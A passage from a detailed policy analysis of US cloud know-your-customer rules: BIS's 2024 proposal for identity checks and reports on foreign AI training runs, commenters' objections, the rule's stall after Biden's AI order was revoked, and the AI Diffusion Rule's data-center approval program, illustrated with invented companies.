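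A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. BIS contradicted itself about when a measure would begin. In the commentary, a determination takes effect 30 days after publication. In the regulation, the Secretary imposes the measure on issuing the determination, but providers have 180 days before they must carry it out, which is how Arnold & Porter read the rule. Trump had also used 180 days, but he counted from the final regulation on identity checks, which would have given providers time to prepare for the whole system. Because BIS counted from each determination, a hacking group named in the Federal Register could have about six months to move, even though Trump had complained that hackers abandon their servers before investigators can obtain a court order.

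### Reporting the training run

Jatobá signs the contract for its cluster on September 2. Biden had not specified when a report was due, and BIS proposed tying it to the signing of the contract. A provider would have had to report a "covered transaction", meaning one by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. The definition of a transaction included proposed deals as well as completed ones, so a report might have been due even earlier.

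BIS gave four examples. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the planned model meets the technical conditions. The others show how far BIS meant to reach:

- A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will spend them on training a covered model. The investment is a covered transaction.
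- A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer. The model is too modest to qualify at first, but adjustments during training, or new insights into its abilities, give the company reason to believe that it will. The transaction becomes a covered one at that point.
- A US company trains a covered model for a foreign customer on machines that stand in a building owned by someone else. The company doing the training has to report it.

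For Jatobá's cluster, the deadlines would run as follows, if BIS also had questions about the first report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2 | Jatobá signs the contract with Straits |
| September 17 | Last day for Straits to report to Potomac (15 days) |
| October 1 | Jatobá starts the training run |
| October 2 | Last day for Potomac to pass the report to BIS (30 days) |
| October 10 | BIS asks Potomac for more information |
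| October 25 | Last day for Potomac to answer (15 days) |
| November 29 | Jatobá's 60 days end |

BIS might therefore first learn of the run a day after it began. If Jatobá had contracted with Potomac directly, Potomac would have had to file by September 17. Even as things stand, Potomac might not be allowed to wait for Straits. It has just made 100,000 chips available to a foreign reseller, and if it knows what they are for, that is arguably a separate covered transaction with its own 15-day deadline. In either case, nobody has to delay the run while BIS reads the report.

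The reseller deadlines also appear to contain a drafting mistake. Straits has 15 days from the transaction or from when it learns of it, but Potomac's 30 days run only from the transaction. If Straits discovers in the sixth week that Jatobá is training a covered model, Potomac's deadline has already passed.

The report had to identify the customer in much the same detail as a CIP. In its commentary, BIS described the rest of the report as simply the existence of the training run, but the regulation required considerably more:

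- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices;
- policies for storing the model's weights securely and controlling access to them;
- any security incident in the previous four years that led to unauthorized access to weights or source code.

Potomac can estimate the operations and knows at least the booking dates. It would have to ask Jatobá about the security of the weights, but BIS did not specify whether it meant the developer's security practices or the provider's. The item on training practices was garbled, calling for "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators". BIS probably meant the model of chip, since "accelerator" is a common word for an AI chip, but Arnold & Porter took it to mean the name of the AI model. Whoever files the report must certify that it is true, correct and complete, and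 must correct any error within 15 days of learning of it.

The rule would treat a reseller that failed to report more leniently than one without a CIP. Potomac would notify Straits of the suspected violation and ask for proof that it had complied or fixed the problem. If further evidence showed that it had not, Potomac would have to suspend service until Straits gave adequate assurances. BIS set no deadlines for these steps, so Jatobá's 60-day run could easily finish before any suspension.

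### The definition without a number

Whether Jatobá's model is covered depends on a definition that BIS left unfinished. A model was covered if it had capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity and either met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" (Biden's term for broadly capable models that could threaten security) or had other "technical parameters of concern". BIS's list of such activities included finding software vulnerabilities, flooding services to knock them offline, choosing targets, tricking people into revealing secrets, and producing disinformation. By 2024, an ordinary chatbot could help somewhat with several of these.

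In practice, the technical conditions would have determined which models the rule covered, because meeting them was enough. BIS planned to publish the conditions later, in interpretive rules, and to update them as the technology changed. It suggested that they might include an amount of computing power, but the proposed text gave no figure, not even the temporary 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Biden's order. An interpretive rule normally explains what an existing regulation means, and an agency can issue one without taking public comments. BIS nonetheless described its future determinations as binding. Commenters in 2024 therefore had to assess a duty without knowing whether it would apply to a few customers a year or thousands, and they might never have had a formal chance to comment on the computing threshold.

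Law firms disliked this definition more than any other part of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warns that it could include any sufficiently large model unless BIS narrowed it with technical parameters. Wilson Sonsini thought BIS might receive reports on nearly every foreign party training an AI model. Both warnings were fair readings of the text, though a threshold anywhere near Biden's would have resolved both concerns. The case for interpretive rules is that changing a number fixed in a regulation takes a year or more, and the industry moves faster than that.

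### What a provider would have to infer

A provider would have had to report a covered transaction only if it had "knowledge" of it. BIS borrowed the definition from the export rules, which allow the government to infer that a company was aware of a high probability of such a transaction if it consciously disregarded or willfully avoided the facts. A provider therefore could not protect itself by deliberately not looking. The annual certification also had to describe the provider's tools for detecting covered training runs, so a provider without an exemption would in effect have needed such tools.

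This standard has been part of the export rules since 1996, and BIS has recently enforced it more aggressively. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), an article on a New York University compliance site, describes a $140 million resolution that BIS and the Justice Department announced in July 2025 with a supplier of chip-design software over exports to China. The BIS settlement was based on what the company had "reason to know", including what it knew was highly probable, and not only on what it actually knew. According to the article, anti-bribery law has applied the same concept since 1988 to companies that pay bribes through agents. A cloud provider with a reseller is in a somewhat similar position.

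Suppose that BIS had adopted Biden's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To know that it had to report Jatobá, a provider would need to establish several things. The customer must be foreign, which the CIP should settle. The work must be training, which Heim and colleagues thought providers could likely recognize. And the run must be large enough. Sixty days hold about 5.2 million seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip the most that Jatobá could do is

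10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 5.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 5.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

If the chips achieve 40% of their maximum, the total falls to about 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A single run would then pass the threshold only if Jatobá spent about half of its booking on it. It might well do so, but developers also use their chips for trial runs, smaller models and testing. Straits and Potomac can calculate the ceiling on the day of the contract, but not how Jatobá will divide its time, which Jatobá itself may not have decided.

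The simplest solution is to ask the customer. This is easy at this scale because Jatobá's engineers will have discussed the cluster with Potomac's for months. If Jatobá lies, Potomac has to rely on the pattern of use. One job that occupies every chip for weeks is hard to mistake for many small ones, but by then the contract is at least a month old. The 15 days also run from when the provider gains knowledge, so Potomac would probably have a new deadline if Jatobá had deceived it.

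The wording favored reporting when in doubt. A provider had to act if it was aware of a high probability that a transaction *could* result in a covered model, which is a much easier test to meet than a high probability that it *will*. Under a literal reading, Jatobá's booking qualifies on the ceiling alone, and a weather agency's booking of the same size might too. BIS knew that providers would want a firmer test, and it asked commenters which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign person was training a covered model, but the only red flags in its own proposal concerned hacking.

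### Costs and penalties

BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. For the low figure, it counted a core group of IaaS providers operating in the United States and assumed that they have no domestic resellers. For the high figure, it added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau counted as telecommunications resellers in 2020. BIS acknowledged that most of these firms probably do not resell cloud services, but it had no data on which ones do. It also could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers have that information.

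BIS estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, or very roughly $11,000 to $93,000 per company. In the high estimate, about 84% of the cost comes from checking new accounts and keeping the CIP up to date. BIS assumed that each company would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, at about 20 minutes each. That number of accounts may be right for a small reseller, but it is surely far too low for the four companies that BIS says dominate the market. The high estimate therefore probably overstates the number of companies and understates the work at the largest ones.

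BIS also allowed an average of 20 minutes for each AI training report. That might be enough time to copy out the customer's details, but not to estimate the number of computing operations and question a developer about four years of security incidents. BIS's estimates included hours for managers and lawyers but nothing for the engineers who would build the tools to detect training runs. BIS did not put a monetary value on the benefits because it lacked data.

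The penalties came from IEEPA. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A person who broke the rule willfully could face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS expected to use civil penalties for unintentional violations.

The maximum civil penalty would have been much higher for large AI contracts. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, Jatobá's cluster costs $288 million, so a provider that failed to report it could in theory owe twice that, or $576 million. For a hacker's rented server, the maximum would be the basic $250,000 or so. A provider with any doubt about a customer like Jatobá would therefore have a strong reason to file a report.

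BIS expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule, and was prepared to give providers up to a year to bring their foreign resellers into compliance. The reporting duty would also have needed the interpretive rule setting out the technical conditions, and BIS gave no date for that rule.

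## Objections to the proposed rule and its fate

BIS received nearly 500 comments on the proposal, according to Friedman, compared with 21 in 2021. Much of the opposition came from companies that the rule would have regulated. Amazon Web Services argued that the rule would drive customers to foreign clouds or to less secure computers of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft wanted BIS to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements*).

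Several commenters who disagreed about much else asked BIS to split the rule in two. BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, wanted separate rules because Trump's order dealt with the misuse of cloud services, while the AI reports dealt with legitimate use of those services. Eleven associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and business groups from Japan and Germany, made the same request in a joint letter released by the technology trade group CCIA (2024). Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to hold off on requiring the AI reports.

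### A conflict with the Stored Communications Act

Unlike the identity checks, the AI reports raised a problem under the Stored Communications Act. This 1986 law bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving the government customer records, except in listed circumstances. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, argued that most IaaS providers fall under this law and that BIS was ordering them to break it.

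Under the proposed rule, Potomac, the invented provider in Virginia, would send BIS its customer Jatobá's name, address and means of payment without waiting for a request. Under the Act, the government needs at least a subpoena to get the same facts. BSA also argued that, for the rest of the report, the government would need a court order to get other records about the customer and a warrant to get anything that revealed the substance of the customer's communications, which might include details of the training.

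The Act makes exceptions for emergencies and consent, but the Center for Democracy & Technology thought neither applied. An emergency under the Act means an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which is different from a national emergency that presidents have renewed every year since 2015. The group also argued that IEEPA's general wording cannot override a specific prohibition. The Global Network Initiative, which works on privacy and free expression, complained in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that BIS had not explained how to reconcile the two laws.

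To get around the problem, BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own training to the US government and that the provider only check that they had done so. The provider would then disclose nothing. A dishonest customer could still file a false report, but it would have to lie to the government in writing. A provider might also get the customer's consent in the contract, although a court could doubt that consent is voluntary when the government has made it a condition of service.

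These objections do not affect the identity checks. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that requiring providers to keep records was compatible with the Act, because the records would stay with the provider until the government obtained them through legal process.

### Which models, and how a provider would know

BIS's definition of a covered model had no numerical threshold, and commenters showed how broadly it could be read. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that BIS's list of malicious activities included producing disinformation, so almost any model that generates text or images might qualify. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought a model would qualify if it could write computer code, which most recent language models could do. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group made up mostly of small and medium-sized internet companies, suggested that even generating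 telephone numbers to dial might count.

This was the easiest objection to meet, because critics themselves proposed a fix. BSA suggested using the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Biden's order. It conceded that this would catch some customers who were not training AI and miss some powerful smaller models, but considered it more objective than BIS's wording. Feldgoise and Dohmen also preferred a computing threshold, as the best of several imperfect options. If BIS set it too low, officials would receive more reports than they could review, and if it was too high, dangerous smaller models would go unreported. Developers also have a strong incentive to use less computing power.

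The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that BIS could not legally add the number later through an interpretive rule. Such a rule may only explain what a regulation already means, and nobody can deduce 10<sup>26</sup> from the phrase "technical parameters of concern". The coalition cited *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture*, a 1996 appeals court case. The department had interpreted a regulation requiring structurally sound enclosures for animals as requiring an eight-foot fence around dangerous ones. The court ruled that the department should have taken public comments first, because it could not derive the eight-foot figure from the regulation. BIS's plan looks vulnerable to the same argument. BIS could have put a starting figure in the proposed rule and taken comments on it, though it would then have had to repeat the process for each update.

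Providers doubted that they could apply even a numerical threshold. The coalition wrote that providers have no means of monitoring what customers run, and "no way of knowing" when a customer is training a model. BSA added that many contracts forbid providers to look at customers' data. But Heim and colleagues thought that providers could likely recognize large-scale training without reading any code. A large training run occupies thousands of chips with a single job for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange results, whereas serving a finished model to the public involves many short, separate jobs whose number rises and falls with demand.

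The coalition's claim may be true for a small web host, but it is much too strong for a provider that has just rented 100,000 chips to one customer. Providers had a better case against the other items in the report, because billing records do not show a customer's training practices or past security breaches, so the provider would have to ask the customer about them.

The coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on the customer's signed answer. That would be reasonable if providers also had to compare the answer with how the hardware was used.

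Feldgoise and Dohmen raised the more basic question of why BIS wanted to monitor training at all. A criminal can use a model that somebody else has published, as some had reportedly done with Meta's Llama 2, without training anything. If the aim was to stop hacking, BIS might do better to look for harmful uses of finished models on rented machines, where technically possible. They asked BIS either to explain the link between training and hacking or to say openly which other dangers worried it.

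There is a reasonable case for monitoring training, although the proposal did not make it. Training a model at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold takes an enormous cluster and several weeks, so there are few runs to watch. Once the model exists, its owner can run it on far fewer chips and in many more places. But this is a reason to oversee powerful AI in general, and it is only loosely connected to the hacking emergency that gave BIS its authority.

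### Customers who might leave

Many industry commenters warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign cloud providers. BSA thought even a short wait for verification would put US providers at a disadvantage, and wanted customers to have access to their accounts in the meantime. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that foreigners might suspect the US government of interfering with American providers, whether or not it was. Feldgoise and Dohmen agreed that AI developers, including those with nothing to hide, might choose foreign providers to avoid the reports.

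A customer who wants one small server can change providers in an afternoon, but Jatobá would find it much harder to leave because it needs an enormous number of advanced chips in one place, and few companies can supply them. It could, however, rent them from the German subsidiary that BIS had exempted. Potomac's group would then keep the revenue, but the US government would not receive the report. For large AI customers, then, the commercial danger was probably smaller than the industry claimed, and the danger to oversight was greater.

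Rules in allied countries would reduce both dangers. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted BIS to persuade allies to adopt matching requirements before it started the AI reports, partly because allies might object to their own developers' secrets going to the US government. BSA imagined an international system in which developers report to their home governments, which then share the information. But if the United States waits, allies may take years to agree, or may see no need to act while it has no rule of its own.

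The eleven associations proposed a quicker compromise: limiting the AI reports to customers from "countries of concern". This would have spared customers like Jatobá, but it would also have given Chinese developers a reason to rent through companies in friendly countries. BIS would then have depended even more on the checks of resellers and beneficial owners that the industry disliked.

European data law was a separate reason for customers to hesitate. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The Center for Democracy & Technology considered the proposed two-year retention period inconsistent with that principle. The associations feared the rule would endanger the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, under which the European Commission treats participating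 American companies as safe recipients of Europeans' data. The Commission's decision might be harder to defend if Europeans came to believe that US providers were collecting data for the police.

European law can allow companies to keep identity records, and it requires banks to keep them for years after a customer leaves. But the GDPR recognizes a legal duty to process data only if the duty comes from European or national law, so a provider could not rely on an American regulation alone. BSA's proposal to cut the retention period from two years to 90 days would have reduced the conflict, but it would also have made the records less useful, since investigators may take longer than that to trace an attack.

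Privacy groups were concerned about Americans as well. To prove that they were US persons, customers would need a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate, because foreigners living in the United States can also get driver's licences. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected providers to keep copies in case of an audit, and asked BIS to require them to destroy the documents promptly after verification. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), a consumer advocacy group, warned that these large collections of personal data could leak. This is the strongest privacy argument against checking every customer's identity, but it is much weaker if only the very largest customers are checked.

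### False identities and the cost of checking

In September 2023, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president, reported on hackers' use of American servers. It concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce the abuse, and nearly every industry critic relied on that conclusion. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the committee expected hackers' demand to increase the trade in stolen identities, so the rule might even harm innocent account holders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited the report when it again asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's order.

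The committee's conclusion was stronger than its evidence justified. It acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of policies that try to distinguish foreign abusers from domestic ones. This lack of data shows only that nobody knew how well the checks would work, though the coalition treated it as proof that they would fail. It also weakens the case of BIS, which had to justify the cost. ITIF likewise complained that the administration had not publicly explained why this policy would work better than others.

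Many critics preferred the exemption for providers with their own anti-abuse programs. The joint letter asked BIS to emphasize this exemption over identity checks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a think tank, thought the exemption could work if BIS set minimum requirements for a program, gave providers time to build one, and followed a fair procedure before revoking an exemption.

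On cost, the coalition compared BIS's figures with a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, a company that sells software for customer checks. BIS had assumed 20 minutes and $39 for each new account. The banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on each review. For a provider with 1,000 new accounts a year, the difference is

1,000 × $39 = $39,000

against $500,000 to $4.5 million. The comparison exaggerates, because banks also investigate where a customer's money comes from, and BIS did not ask for that. A more relevant figure came from one of the coalition's members, which estimated that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. BIS's high estimate averaged about $93,000 per company.

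The coalition also thought that BIS had counted the wrong companies. BIS counted some 1,800 telecommunications resellers, while the coalition pointed to a census category for hosting and data processing with more than 17,000 firms. At BIS's own figure of $93,000 each, 17,000 firms would pay about $1.6 billion a year, roughly nine times the high estimate. Many of those firms would surely fall outside the rule, but its definition, which the coalition thought might cover blogging platforms, makes it hard to tell how many.

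BIS could have spared small companies by exempting cheap services, and the coalition proposed exempting everything sold on the mass market. That would have defeated the purpose of Trump's order, because a hacker who needs a disposable server will usually rent a mass-market service. For other services, the coalition wanted to let providers treat any customer who signed up from an American internet address as American, even though the same filing pointed out that criminals disguise their internet addresses.

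A high threshold would have exempted small web hosts from the AI reports with almost no loss of oversight, because none of them could offer a cluster large enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The coalition said resellers closely guard their customer lists and would not want to share them with suppliers that might sell to the same customers. BSA added that a provider cannot see inside a reseller's systems and so cannot judge whether the reseller is making an honest effort to stop hackers. BIS could have addressed the first objection by letting resellers send sensitive details directly to the Commerce Department. It had no similarly simple way to address the second, short of inspecting foreign companies itself.

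Finally, the coalition doubted that IEEPA allowed the identity checks, because the law covers transactions with a foreign interest and providers would have to check Americans too. This argument seems weak, because providers can't identify their foreign customers without also checking Americans, and American banks already screen all their customers to find the few whom IEEPA sanctions forbid them to serve.

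### The research case for provider oversight

Shortly before Biden signed his order in October 2023, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed a scheme aimed at AI from the start. The government would work with industry to set a computing threshold high enough not to affect ordinary customers, and would change it as the technology developed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report those that posed a high risk. The government would also need to build up its own expert staff to design and enforce the scheme, and it would have to persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

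Egan and Heim saw an advantage in oversight by cloud providers over export controls on chips. Once a manufacturer has shipped a chip, the government can do little about how the buyer uses it. A cloud provider keeps the chip, so it can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time. The scheme could also warn the government of sudden advances in AI and close the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. Egan and Heim did not claim that it would deal with every danger from AI.

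CSET made a related point in its comment on the advanced chip rule. It said BIS could try to stop Chinese companies from renting controlled chips abroad by restricting what US persons do for them, but the restriction would work only as well as providers' customer checks, because Chinese customers could hide their location or identity. On this view, identity checks are useful even without a requirement to report AI training.

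Heim and colleagues developed the idea of using cloud providers to oversee AI training in *Governing Through the Cloud*, published in March 2024 while the docket was still open. They gave providers four roles: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing the rules. They used Biden's order as a case study and considered it a beginning, since it mainly covered record-keeping. They also described how the government could add the other roles. Their main reservations were about customers' confidentiality and foreign providers, which also dominated the docket.

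The research and the industry comments therefore had more in common than the tone of the comments suggests. BSA wrote that know-your-customer rules could play an important role for AI if they focused on the most capable models. The proposed rule combined that narrow task with identity checks across the mass market for cloud services, and most of the complaints about cost, privacy and small businesses concerned those broader checks.

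A few commenters wanted a tougher rule. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) warned that BIS would mostly examine providers' written procedures and have little chance to see whether providers followed them. It suggested that each provider submit a small random sample of real cases every year. This seems a sensible addition that would take little work, especially since BIS expected to monitor the whole industry with two full-time employees, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition.

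The Center for AI Policy also wanted reports on foreign customers whose computing could make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. President Obama's 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks could not easily support that requirement, but the group pointed out that it could rest on the national emergency President Bill Clinton had declared over the spread of such weapons in Executive Order 12938. The narrow focus on hacking thus resulted partly from which emergency was chosen, and a president could have widened it without new legislation.

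### What became of the rule

On the day the comment period closed, Allison and Triolo (2024) wrote in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that they expected final rules before the end of the year. BIS had issued none when Biden left office. Even if BIS had answered only the objection about the Stored Communications Act, it would probably have had to redesign the AI report and might have had to ask for comments again.

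On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the AI order and identify anything that might conflict with a policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The review presumably covered the cloud proposal, since BIS had written it partly to carry out Biden's order, but Trump did not mention it by name. The proposal had never been binding, so there were no requirements to suspend.

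The revocation removed the instruction to write the AI reporting rule and the Secretary of Commerce's authority under that order to use the president's emergency powers for it. It did not touch Trump's own order of 2021. The parts of the proposal therefore ended up with different foundations:

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Status of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on a US provider's own foreign customers | Executive Order 13984 (Trump, 2021) | In force |
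| Special measures against a person or country | Executive Order 13984 (Trump, 2021) | In force |
| Identity checks on the customers of foreign resellers | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Revoked |
| Reports on foreign customers training large AI models | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Revoked |

BIS's authority to require the reseller checks is uncertain. Trump had named foreign resellers as part of the problem in 2021, so BIS might argue that it cannot carry out his order properly if they can hide their customers. But only Biden had specifically told the Commerce Department to make resellers check identities.

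Executive Order 13984 was still in force in 2026, so a rule on identity checks remains possible, but the order alone does not require providers to do anything. Special measures cannot bind anyone yet either, because Trump made them depend on a final version of such a rule. More than five years after he complained about hackers renting American servers, providers could still largely decide how carefully to check new customers.

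The federal government tracks each rulemaking by a regulation identifier number. The Department of Commerce's 2021 advance notice was numbered 0605-AA61, and the Federal Register lists the January 2024 proposed rule under 0694-AJ35. No final rule or withdrawal notice under the later number had been found by late 2026. The proposed rule's place in the federal regulatory agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules, is also unclear. BIS could have moved it to the agenda's inactive list, or stopped work on it, without publishing a withdrawal notice.

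## The AI Diffusion Rule's conditions on data-center operators

While its cloud proposal was stalled, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to use its power over chip exports instead. Renting out a chip was generally not an export, but shipping one to a data center abroad was. BIS could therefore ask an operator that needed permission to receive chips for promises about how it would guard them and whom it would let use them. In return, the operator would no longer need a licence for each shipment. BIS offered these terms to a limited set of countries in October 2024 and extended them to most of the world in January 2025 through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

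### The 2024 program for approved data centers

A validated end user (VEU) is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled goods. The program already existed for companies in China and India. In a rule published on October 2, 2024, BIS opened it to data centers in other countries where exports of advanced AI chips needed a licence, which then included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Data centers in countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China, Russia and Iran, were not eligible.

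An applicant had to describe its physical security, cybersecurity plan, network and suppliers, and explain how much computing power each intended use would need. It also had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented it, and agree to visits by American officials. BIS would consider whether the host government had given assurances about safe use of the chips.

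A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided on applications. *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a unanimous vote for approval, so any one department could block a data center. After approval, BIS would send a letter with conditions suited to the risk, which could include a limit on the computing power the operator could provide to "entities or countries of concern".

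An approved operator would report twice a year on the chips it had received, how it was using them, and who its customers were, with a description of each customer's use. These reports would cover more than those in the January 2024 cloud proposal, which were limited to foreign customers training large models. But the program was voluntary, and BIS expected only about ten applications.

### A licence requirement for the whole world

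In October 2024, a data center in Brazil or Poland could buy advanced AI chips without a licence, so its operator had no reason to apply. The Diffusion Rule then required a licence to send the chips to any country. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and some less powerful chips with high performance for their size. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold.

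BIS said it applied the requirement worldwide mainly because Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips, and because doing so would let it see where large numbers of chips were going. BIS also wanted to keep the largest training clusters in countries where it thought theft and diversion were less likely.

How much the requirement mattered depended on the country:

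- **Allied countries.** BIS listed Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, along with the United States itself. Companies based there could generally still buy chips without a licence if they signed a certificate.
- **Arms-embargoed countries.** BIS left its strict controls on Country Group D:5 and Macau unchanged, and would normally refuse a licence.
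- **Middle-group countries.** Everywhere else, BIS limited the number of chips. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this group at about 120 countries.

The location of a company's headquarters mattered as well as the location of its data center. A data center in Germany with a Brazilian parent company could not use the exception for allied countries. The list of allied countries included ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out the other 17, including Poland and Portugal.

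### How chips could reach a middle-group country

The simplest route was an exception for small orders. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

The White House gave the same estimate, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. BIS could set a generous limit because 1,700 H100s, running at 40% of their maximum speed, would need more than four and a half years to reach Biden's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

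A buyer that wanted more could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would normally approve it until the country had used up its total allocation for 2025 to 2027, which was 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s. After that, BIS would refuse. If the country's government promised to protect the chips, BIS could up to double the allocation, to about 100,000 H100s.

An operator that accepted BIS's oversight could get chips outside this allocation. The Diffusion Rule divided the 2024 program into two kinds of approval, and the company that owned the chips had to apply for either kind. If another company operated the chips, that company needed its own approval.

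A **national VEU** could build data centers in one country, and needed a separate approval for each additional country. Companies based anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau could generally apply. Each approval came with a limit on the chips that the company could have installed in that country:

| Period | Limit per company, per country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
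| April–June 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These limits are running totals, so a company with 40,000 H100s in March 2025 could add only 20,000 by June. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits about 12 months behind its forecast of the clusters that developers would need for the most advanced models.

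A **universal VEU** could build data centers in many countries under a single approval, but only companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply. BIS allowed a universal VEU to place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power in middle-group countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American one also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The total included chips owned by the company's parent and subsidiaries.

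Neither kind of VEU used up the host country's allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company whose licensed chips count against the country's allocation until it becomes a national VEU and gets its own. Several national VEUs could operate in one country, and by the end of 2025 five of them could together have had 500,000 H100s there, ten times the country's basic allocation. The "country cap" therefore limited only operators that had not accepted oversight, which gave them a reason to accept it.

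### Planning one company's capacity

Suppose that Potomac, the invented cloud provider in Virginia, plans to own 400,000 H100s, or about 6.3 billion TPP. It wants to put some of them in Germany, Brazil and Singapore. As a universal VEU, it could have at most:

- 50% of 400,000, or 200,000 chips, outside the United States;
- 25% of 400,000, or 100,000 chips, in all middle-group countries together;
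- 7% of 400,000, or 28,000 chips, in Brazil, and the same number in Singapore.

The following plan meets all the limits:

| Location | Group | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Home | 224,000 | 56% |
| Germany | Allied | 120,000 | 30% |
| Brazil | Middle | 28,000 | 7% |
| Singapore | Middle | 28,000 | 7% |

Potomac has only 14% of its chips in middle-group countries, so it could still expand in India or Poland. But Brazil is already at the 7% limit for a single country, so each chip added there requires about 13 more elsewhere (93 ÷ 7 ≈ 13.3). To have 60,000 chips in Brazil, Potomac would need about 857,000 in total.

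Potomac could instead apply to be a national VEU in Brazil, which would allow 60,000 chips from April 2025. It would have to give BIS a list of its Brazilian customers, and Brazil's government might have to reach an arrangement with the United States. Potomac would also have to give up its universal status or never seek it, since the 7% limit covers everything a universal VEU owns.

An ordinary licence might have been another way around the limit, because the rule was ambiguous about American companies abroad. Under one clause, officials were to presume approval, with no numerical limit, for companies based in allied countries or the United States. The next clause applied the country allocation to any export to a middle-group country. Both clauses cover Potomac's data center in Brazil.

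Potomac did not need VEU status for the German data center, because it could have used the exception for allied countries, which did not limit the number of chips. VEU status was useful mainly in the middle group of countries, and because its limits were percentages, it was worth much more to a large company than to a small one. As a universal VEU, a cloud provider with a million H100s could put 70,000 in Brazil. A provider with 20,000 could put only 1,400 there, fewer than an ordinary buyer could get each year through the small-order exception.

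### What operators had to do in return

BIS listed the duties of both kinds of VEU in a single set of guidelines. Most of these duties protected the chips from theft or diversion, and only a few dealt with what customers used the chips for.

| Duty | What it mainly concerned |
|---|---|
| Meet federal security standards and pass an outside audit every year | Custody of chips and data |
| Vet staff and watch for insider threats | Custody of chips and data |
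| Track shipments, count chips twice a year and dispose of old ones securely | Custody of chips |
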